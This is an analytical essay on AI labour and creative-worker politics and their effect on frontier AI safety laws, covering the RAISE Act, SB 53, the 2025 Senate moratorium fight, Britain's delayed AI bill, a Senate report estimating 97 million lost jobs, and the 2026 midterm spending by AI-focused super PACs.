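Accounts differ about whether Hochul also removed independent audits, but the legislature probably dropped them before the bill reached her. Cooley lists an annual audit among the duties that the amendments dropped. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes that duty to the bill "as introduced", and the firm's summary of the version that passed in June doesn't mention it. California's committee staff wrote in July that the RAISE Act required audits, but they cited an earlier print of the bill than the one that reached Hochul. MultiState notes that the legislature also dropped the whistleblower clause before passage, so in New York too, the provision most clearly linked to workers' rights was among the first removed.

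It is fairly clear that AI companies and start-ups wanted the text to resemble California's. Axios reported that they had been urging this, and their lobbyists argued that uniform state rules would give the industry certainty. OpenAI lobbied Hochul directly, as did Leading the Future, a political fund that received millions of dollars from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The bill's sponsors, in an account published by the New York State Senate, also blamed technology lobbyists and venture capitalists. They have an obvious reason to blame a rich opponent for their concessions, but the reporting and the companies' own arguments support their account.

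About a week before she signed the RAISE Act, Hochul went to SAG-AFTRA's New York office to sign two bills that the actors' union had championed. One forbids using a dead performer's digital replica in a film or similar work without prior consent. The other requires advertisers to disclose when an ad contains a synthetic performer. NYC CLC's *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*, an announcement from the city's federation of unions, quotes the union's local president, Ezra Knight, who said her choice of venue "speaks volumes" about the union's leadership.

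The sequence resembles September 2024, when Newsom signed two replica laws at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters and then vetoed SB 1047. Reports that Hochul planned to rewrite the RAISE Act came out at about the time she visited the union. Someone who believed the artists' suspicion about Newsom would naturally suspect Hochul of the same tactic, using a popular law for actors to distract from a weaker law on catastrophic risk.

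For that to be substitution, however, the performers' laws would have had to relieve some of the pressure on Hochul to keep the RAISE Act strong. The known pressure came from its sponsors, parents' groups and the Public Employees Federation, and a law on advertisements gave them nothing. The performers' laws also bind advertisers and producers, so signing them did little harm to OpenAI and its allies and gave Hochul no reason to compensate them elsewhere. The simpler explanation, on this evidence, is that the two ceremonies merely coincided. New York's governors leave difficult bills until December, as Hochul did in 2023 with a ban on non-compete agreements that she vetoed on 22 December, so several prominent laws are bound to be signed within the same two weeks.

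### The exemption that would have suspended frontier AI laws

The best example of a carve-out that threatened catastrophic-risk rules came from Congress. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version would instead have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in broadband funding.

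Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the moratorium's leading opponents. Her state has a large music industry and had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from imitation by AI. On 30 June she and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, announced a compromise that would cut it to five years and exempt several kinds of state law. Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported that she gave up her plan to strike the moratorium from the bill and said that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

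The exemption covered general laws on matters such as child safety, deceptive business practices, the right of publicity, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It did not cover frontier AI bills. According to the magazine Reason, the funding condition applied to "any law or regulation" that regulated AI models, as those bills do. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act less than three weeks earlier, and SB 53 was waiting in the California Assembly. A state that wanted the money could not have enforced its rules on bioweapons risk until 2030, though it could have kept its protections for singers.

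The deal matched the pattern that safety campaigners fear. A senator who spoke for creative workers had won an exemption for them and was about to stop opposing a measure that would have harmed everyone else's laws.

The creators' side did not accept the exemption, which applied only if a state law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, argued that this condition might leave even the ELVIS Act unenforceable, since any law against misusing AI burdens AI to some extent. Supporters of the deal also thought the exemption conceded little. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, said that it only clarified what was already true, because the moratorium had never applied to general laws.

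The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* gathered objections from a wide range of groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and a road safety coalition worried about driverless cars. Songwriters of North America said the compromise amendment was far too friendly to the technology industry and would leave songwriters without adequate recourse when their work or likeness was exploited. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the exemptions meaningless.

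Blackburn had abandoned the deal by the end of the same day, as EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) describes. With the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins, she sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, which the Senate approved 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July. PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes her explanation that the states were "out there protecting our entertainers", as well as children, and that Congress had not passed such protections.

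IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reported that the revised moratorium had momentum until Blackburn withdrew, so her withdrawal seems to have been decisive for the compromise. Her two stated reasons were protecting performers and protecting children. The demand to protect performers, which had produced the exemption, therefore helped to defeat it. The near-unanimous vote exaggerates how much opposition there was, because senators often join the winning side once the result is clear.

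The outcome of this case contradicts the claim that creative workers' demands push out catastrophic-risk rules. The RAISE Act and SB 53 could go ahead partly because a senator from a music state was worried about singers. But if Cruz had improved his offer slightly by dropping the words about an undue burden, songwriters might have been satisfied, and the frontier AI bills would have lost an ally who was never defending them specifically. A coalition that depends on separate grievances is vulnerable to this kind of offer whenever Congress returns to preemption.

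### Britain's wider bill

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The government initially planned a short bill covering only those models. It didn't include the bill in its early legislation, and press reports in February 2025 attributed the delay partly to the new Trump administration's hostility to regulation.

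Meanwhile, a copyright dispute grew over ministers' proposal to let AI companies train on creative works unless the owners opted out. Peers in the House of Lords, supported by musicians such as Elton John, repeatedly amended a separate data bill to make the companies reveal which works they had used. The government resisted, and the bill passed in June 2025 without that requirement.

That same month, press reports said the planned AI bill would be at least a year late because ministers now preferred a "comprehensive" one that would cover copyright as well as safety. This is the clearest example of overloading. A narrow measure on frontier models would have affected a few companies, whereas a bill that also settled copyright would have to satisfy publishers, musicians, film studios and every firm that trains AI. The creative industries had not asked to delay safety rules and could have got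 what they wanted from the data bill, but the government rejected their demands in that bill and then combined copyright with safety.

Copyright demands therefore probably lengthened the delay, but they did not start it. The short bill was already in trouble by February, for reasons that had more to do with Washington and attracting investment. A government eager to regulate frontier models could have passed it while still debating copyright.

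### When the workers' bill lost

In 2025, California Governor Newsom signed a frontier AI bill, SB 53, and vetoed a workers' bill, SB 7, which is not what we would expect if politicians used worker laws as a substitute for catastrophic-risk rules. On 18 September, a business coalition asked him to reject SB 7 in CalChamber's *SB 7 Coalition Veto Request* (2025), objecting that the bill covered public and private employers of every size in every industry and regulated even low-risk uses of software. He signed SB 53 on 29 September, and two weeks later CalChamber (2025) thanked him for vetoing SB 7. In January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026) still listed SB 7 among the vetoed bills.

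The number of businesses each bill covered helps explain the difference. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that met SB 53's thresholds for both computing power and revenue: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. One of them supported the bill. SB 7 would have affected restaurants, hospitals and warehouses across the state, any of which could complain to a legislator. The Chamber of Commerce objected to both bills, but it asked for changes to SB 53 and a veto of SB 7.

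A governor who wants to be seen to act on AI may thus find a frontier AI bill politically easier to sign than a labor bill, especially once the audits and the largest fines have been removed. That could hurt labor, because he could point to the catastrophic-risk law when people ask what he has done about AI. There's no evidence that Newsom reasoned this way, and he had received objections to SB 7 itself from a large part of the state's economy. But unions have at least as much reason as safety campaigners to worry that an ally's bill will be signed in place of theirs.

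In September 2026 California enacted both a law on AI auditing and a law on dismissals decided by AI alone. This counts against the idea that a legislature has room for only one kind of AI law. A year earlier, the state had dropped audits from SB 53 and the governor had vetoed SB 7. The two laws are weaker evidence about catastrophic-risk rules in particular, because auditors can examine hiring software as well as frontier models, and the enactment of both laws doesn't show what either bill gave up before it passed.

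Congress has not yet had to choose between job or creative-work protections and catastrophic-risk rules. Senator Mark Kelly's bill for displaced workers puts no safety duties on developers, so Congress could one day pass it instead of a federal frontier AI law. It could also pass both, as California did with its two laws.

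## Which politicians does a jobs message win, and which does it lose?

A jobs message does best with Democrats who already distrust technology companies. It has persuaded a few Republicans to support modest measures, such as counting layoffs, but it hasn't persuaded the Trump administration. In the November 2026 midterm elections, which gave Democrats both houses of Congress, close ties to the AI industry seem to have hurt some candidates. The elections are weaker evidence about job loss as a campaign issue, because the winners reporters singled out mostly campaigned against data centers.

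### Three alliances and their costs

Leicht, who expects jobs to crowd other AI issues out of politics, thinks safety groups can side with threatened workers, side with the people building AI, or stay out of the fight. Each choice would lose them some politicians' support.

Siding with workers mainly helps safety campaigners slow AI development, because both groups have reasons to want that. But the campaigners lose access to officials such as David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's AI adviser. A safety group might persuade Sacks that careful testing belongs in a pro-technology program, but not if it has just marched with people who want to keep AI out of their offices.

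The case for siding with the builders is that many safety campaigners also believe advanced AI could bring enormous benefits, and disagree with the companies mostly about how easy it is to avoid disaster. Campaigners could "speak Republican" and get modest rules from the faction in power without winning an election. But they would share the blame if voters turned against AI.

Staying out would leave costly measures, such as a slowdown or a large international body, without political backing, and it works only if every group stays neutral.

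By that reasoning, neutrality was no longer possible in 2026. PauseAI was collecting workers' stories, and Humans First had a staff member building a coalition on the left. Public First, a network of political committees that favors stricter AI rules, allied itself with the head of an AI company by taking money from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, although Amodei also wanted regulation.

### Can a safety movement do without a mass following?

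Leicht also opposes building a popular movement. He told Transformer that the safety community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy of Humans First called this view typical of the community's "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will eventually pass something on AI and that the organized groups that turn up will decide what is in it. If safety advocates stay away, their concerns "will be left out". John Sherman of the AI Risk Network, whose own main worry is extinction, agrees with McCoy. He says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", and wants the movement to reach out to parents, people who live near data centers and anyone uneasy about AI at work.

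The state laws of 2025 are evidence for both sides. California and New York enacted frontier AI bills even though most of the unions involved contributed little more than signatures, so a mass following wasn't necessary. But both bills lost their toughest provisions after industry lobbying, and nobody with many voters behind them fought hard to keep independent audits or the ban on releasing dangerous models. McCoy would say the bills were weakened because they lacked a constituency.

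Sherman's career shows the risk that worries Leicht. The Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies' work down. More than a few clips like that would seriously hurt a group that depends on its credibility with officials.

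The mass following also barely exists yet. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. An AI-generated illustration of the event showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". The signs Transformer's reporter saw were more esoteric, including one expressing hope that the companies' chips would shatter.

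### Democrats: Sanders and the 97 million jobs

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has taken up the jobs message more fully than anyone else in Congress. In October 2025 his staff published the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), named for the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. It warned that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. The staff reached that number in four steps:

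1. They took descriptions of 774 occupations from a federal database, which breaks them down into 15,638 tasks.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's models, to judge whether machines would be able to do each task within ten years: fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all.
3. They combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, counting its core tasks double.
4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people employed in that occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

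The last step weakens the estimate most. The staff don't give their conversion formula, and they treat a task a machine could do as part of a job that an employer will cut. They estimate that 40% of registered nurses' jobs, or 1.3 million, would be lost, but a hospital that automated its nurses' paperwork might instead give them more time with patients. The calculation also leaves out the price of the machines, how fast employers adopt them, and any new jobs. The ratings are a chatbot's guesses about future technology, including robots, since the estimated losses include 61% of janitors' jobs.

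The country had roughly 150 million payroll jobs in 2023, so the estimate amounts to almost two in three of them. In an April 2026 speech, the AFL-CIO's Liz Shuler used a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace about 7% of workers in ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast. Both forecasts cover ten years, but the first is about nine times as high.

Sanders's staff were open about their method. They wrote that nobody knows what will happen and called the result "one potential future". But they put the number in the subtitle, where an opponent can dismiss it by pointing out that they asked ChatGPT. The same document has better evidence. A JPMorgan Chase executive told investors that staff numbers in the bank's operations would fall by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%. Amazon's chief executive expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce.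 Other entries are weaker, such as the one that lists Microsoft's layoffs next to a general remark about investing in AI.

The ChatGPT estimate supports the claim that AI may be able to do some tasks in many occupations, but not a count of lost jobs. A safety group that repeated the number would be putting its own reputation behind it. The estimate is also of little use to performers, because the staff excluded some creative occupations.

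The remedies would redistribute power and money: a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on robots, and workers electing at least 45% of a large company's board. None would require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities. The staff come close to the subject when they imagine software engineers building their own replacements, which could then build replacements of their own. People who worry about loss of control fear this, but the staff treat it as an employment problem.

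Four months later, Sanders went to Berkeley to meet Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Transformer suggested that he took up this concern before other politicians because his politics already focused on unaccountable billionaires. If so, distrust of the companies led him from worrying about layoffs to worrying about extinction, and other Democrats who share that distrust might follow.

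### Democrats who are friendlier to the industry

Democrats are divided on AI regulation, as their split over SB 1047 showed. Leading the Future, the industry-funded network that had lobbied Governor Hochul over the RAISE Act, has a Democratic arm. It spent almost $600,000 on Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who says he has concerns about AI but wants federal law to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". It also spent more than $300,000 in the primary on Jared Moskowitz of Florida, who kept his seat. Ben McAdams of Utah was among the network's biggest beneficiaries, yet he has called for federal guardrails and said that AI could "destroy our kids", so a politician's donors are an imperfect guide to how he will vote.

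At the other end of the House Democratic caucus, Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the new majority to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, beat a progressive challenger in her primary with the help of more than $1.6 million from Public First. After the election she promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal technical standards for generative AI. Her statement, as quoted in the press, did not mention jobs. So some of the Democrats most useful to a frontier AI bill may not need a jobs message, and a campaign that attacked every AI company could alienate them.

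### Republicans: counting layoffs

Leicht expected the jobs issue to divide Donald Trump's coalition. Its economic populists won votes by promising jobs, while its "tech right", the executives and investors around Sacks, considers slowing AI down unconscionable. Leicht saw an early version of this dispute in December 2024, when the two factions fought over visas for skilled foreign workers and the tech right more or less won. In January 2025 Trump praised Stargate, the AI infrastructure plan, for the jobs it would create. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who promoted the plan with him, expects AI to disrupt work so badly that society will need a new social contract.

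Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the clearest example of the populist side. In November 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would have the Labor Department collect and publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining tied to AI. By April 2026, Broadband Breakfast was describing federal action as stalled.

The bill would replace forecasts like Sanders's with counts, which would help everyone in the debate, but the counts would depend on employers' own explanations for layoffs. A company that wants to impress investors may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway, and one that fears bad publicity may blame the economy. The bill also doesn't address AI developers or the safety of their models. Two months earlier, Hawley had introduced a separate bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that does.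 Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require evaluations of advanced AI systems for catastrophic risks such as loss of control and weaponization. Hawley supports both causes, but a Republican colleague who backs the layoffs bill won't necessarily back a frontier AI bill.

Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, and Senator Mark Kelly went a little further in a letter to Trump. They endorsed the AFL-CIO's principles and, FedScoop reported, told the administration that it could act on them without waiting for Congress. They also addressed the letter to Sacks, whose side of the coalition was the least likely to agree. Bob Harvie, a Democrat who ran for Fitzpatrick's seat, has since appeared among the election's winners, so Fitzpatrick seems to be leaving Congress.

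The White House has its own jobs message. Its AI Action Plan calls for investment in electricians, air-conditioning technicians and other workers who will build the industry's infrastructure. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said the plan used worker-first language, but "there’s nothing that talks about preventing people from losing jobs". According to Sanders's staff, who are critics of the administration, the plan also calls for cutting AI-related federal money to states with "burdensome" rules. *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), published before the midterms in the Swedish working-life magazine Arbetsvärlden, reported that Shuler called AI the greatest threat to jobs and that Trump disagreed. This administration can easily answer a warning about layoffs by pointing to construction jobs.

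Republicans outside the White House were more open to regulation, though not mainly because of jobs. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he still came out in favor of state AI regulation. Public First backed Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Her legislation is much closer to a catastrophic-risk provision than anything in the layoffs bill or Fitzpatrick's letter. It also fits the message tests in which warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters. A campaign seeking Republican votes for safety testing would probably gain more by talking about weapons than about layoffs.

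### What the 2026 elections tested

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their spending totals. A smaller committee, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June to oppose the industry's groups. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* summarizes its record.

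| Group | What it wants | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 congressional candidates won |
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled |
| Guardrails Alliance | To defeat industry-backed candidates | More than $1 million against two candidates | Both candidates lost |

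The win rates don't show that voters preferred Leading the Future's position, because it spread its money over many safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis of federal election records, found that only 5% of the two big networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks competed mostly in the primaries, where they spent $50.7 million.

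About two-fifths of that, $21.3 million, was spent for or against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan and lost to Micah Lasher in June. Public First spent $15 million for Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him (these figures come to slightly more than Sledge's). Politico wrote that technology money had "buried" him, but his side had almost twice as much money, so he was probably in trouble for other reasons as well.

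The race was a poor test of the jobs message because Bores was known for a frontier AI bill, which he had argued for by talking about viruses and building codes. The race did hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a second $25 million donation after an outcry from employees, and in October the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he wouldn't give again. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

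Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws won seats in the House. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Manny Rutinel of Colorado made his record on AI regulation central to his campaign. Wiener is an expert on catastrophic risk, while Rutinel's work is closer to what unions want, because Colorado's 2024 law was mainly about discrimination by automated systems, such as hiring software.

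Published tallies sort campaign spending by committee and candidate, not by message, so they don't show how much anyone spent on advertisements about job loss. Reporters' descriptions of the campaigns are the next best evidence, and they mostly emphasize other issues. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, credited data centers in the victories of Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin. Annie Andrews, who took a Senate seat in South Carolina from a Republican with $4.8 million of industry-linked support, ran on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia talked in his victory speech about technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. Sledge names AI's threat to jobs beside data centers as a cause of public outrage, but no prominent winner in these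 accounts made layoffs the center of the campaign.

That goes against Leicht's forecast that jobs would be the first question at every press conference about AI. The permits and power that AI companies need, which he had mentioned only in passing, came up first instead. Nobody can vote against layoffs, which are scattered, but a town can vote on a data center within its borders, as 43 cities did this year when they restricted construction.

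Voters said that AI mattered. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their choice. That is a big change from 2025 surveys, in which hardly anyone named AI unprompted. But the question combined AI with data centers, and a voter can call any number of things a major factor. Voters were also thinking about prices, the war with Iran and Trump, and a wave that size would have elected many Democrats who never mentioned AI.

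Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, thought the issue had hurt her party and said the message of beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Some Republicans may therefore change their position before 2028. Congress cannot regulate frontier AI unless some do. After the vote, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that such a law needs 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump could veto it. Winning over only Democrats can be enough to pass state laws in California and New York, but not a federal law.

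### Did the AFL-CIO make AI a leading issue?

In June, Shuler told Semafor's Mueller that AI would be "a key driver" of the midterms and probably "the driving issue". She called unions the "unique messenger" who could turn workers' anxiety about AI into results. The federation's poll supported her reasoning, as it had found that workers trusted unions more than anyone to protect them from AI.

The federation said it had reached more than 16 million union voters and that union households favored Democrats by 21 points, up from nine in 2024. AI wasn't prominent in its account of what motivated them. Its pre-election memo focused on members' enthusiasm and their trust in their unions, though Gruenberg (2026), in *Voter enthusiasm among union members soars this time around*, notes that the memo's survey did not go deeply into issues. In Common Dreams' *'Blue Wave Was Union-Made'* (2026), Shuler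 lists workers' demands as higher wages, lower costs, health care, access to unions, accountability for billionaire executives and a check on Trump, but does not list AI. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union, who had called for AI safety in September, talked about public schools and the cost of living in the statement quoted in Gruenberg's *AFL-CIO* (2026).

Shuler did keep raising AI in October, and she had said in June that state legislatures were "where the game is", so the federation may have done its work on AI elsewhere. It also had a good reason to keep quiet about data centers, the part of the issue that voters cared about most. Democrats were winning by attacking data centers, but union electricians were being paid to wire them. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) reported on Labor Day that the International Brotherhood of Electrical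 Workers had asked its 900,000 members to press their elected officials to oppose any moratorium on data centers.

Shepherd Express' *Unions Hope Their Ground Game Makes a Difference in the November Elections* followed steelworker DeLeon Jamison as he canvassed union homes in Milwaukee. He was willing to talk about data centers on the doorstep. He wanted communities to have a say in where companies put them, and said the projects meant immediate jobs for the construction trades.
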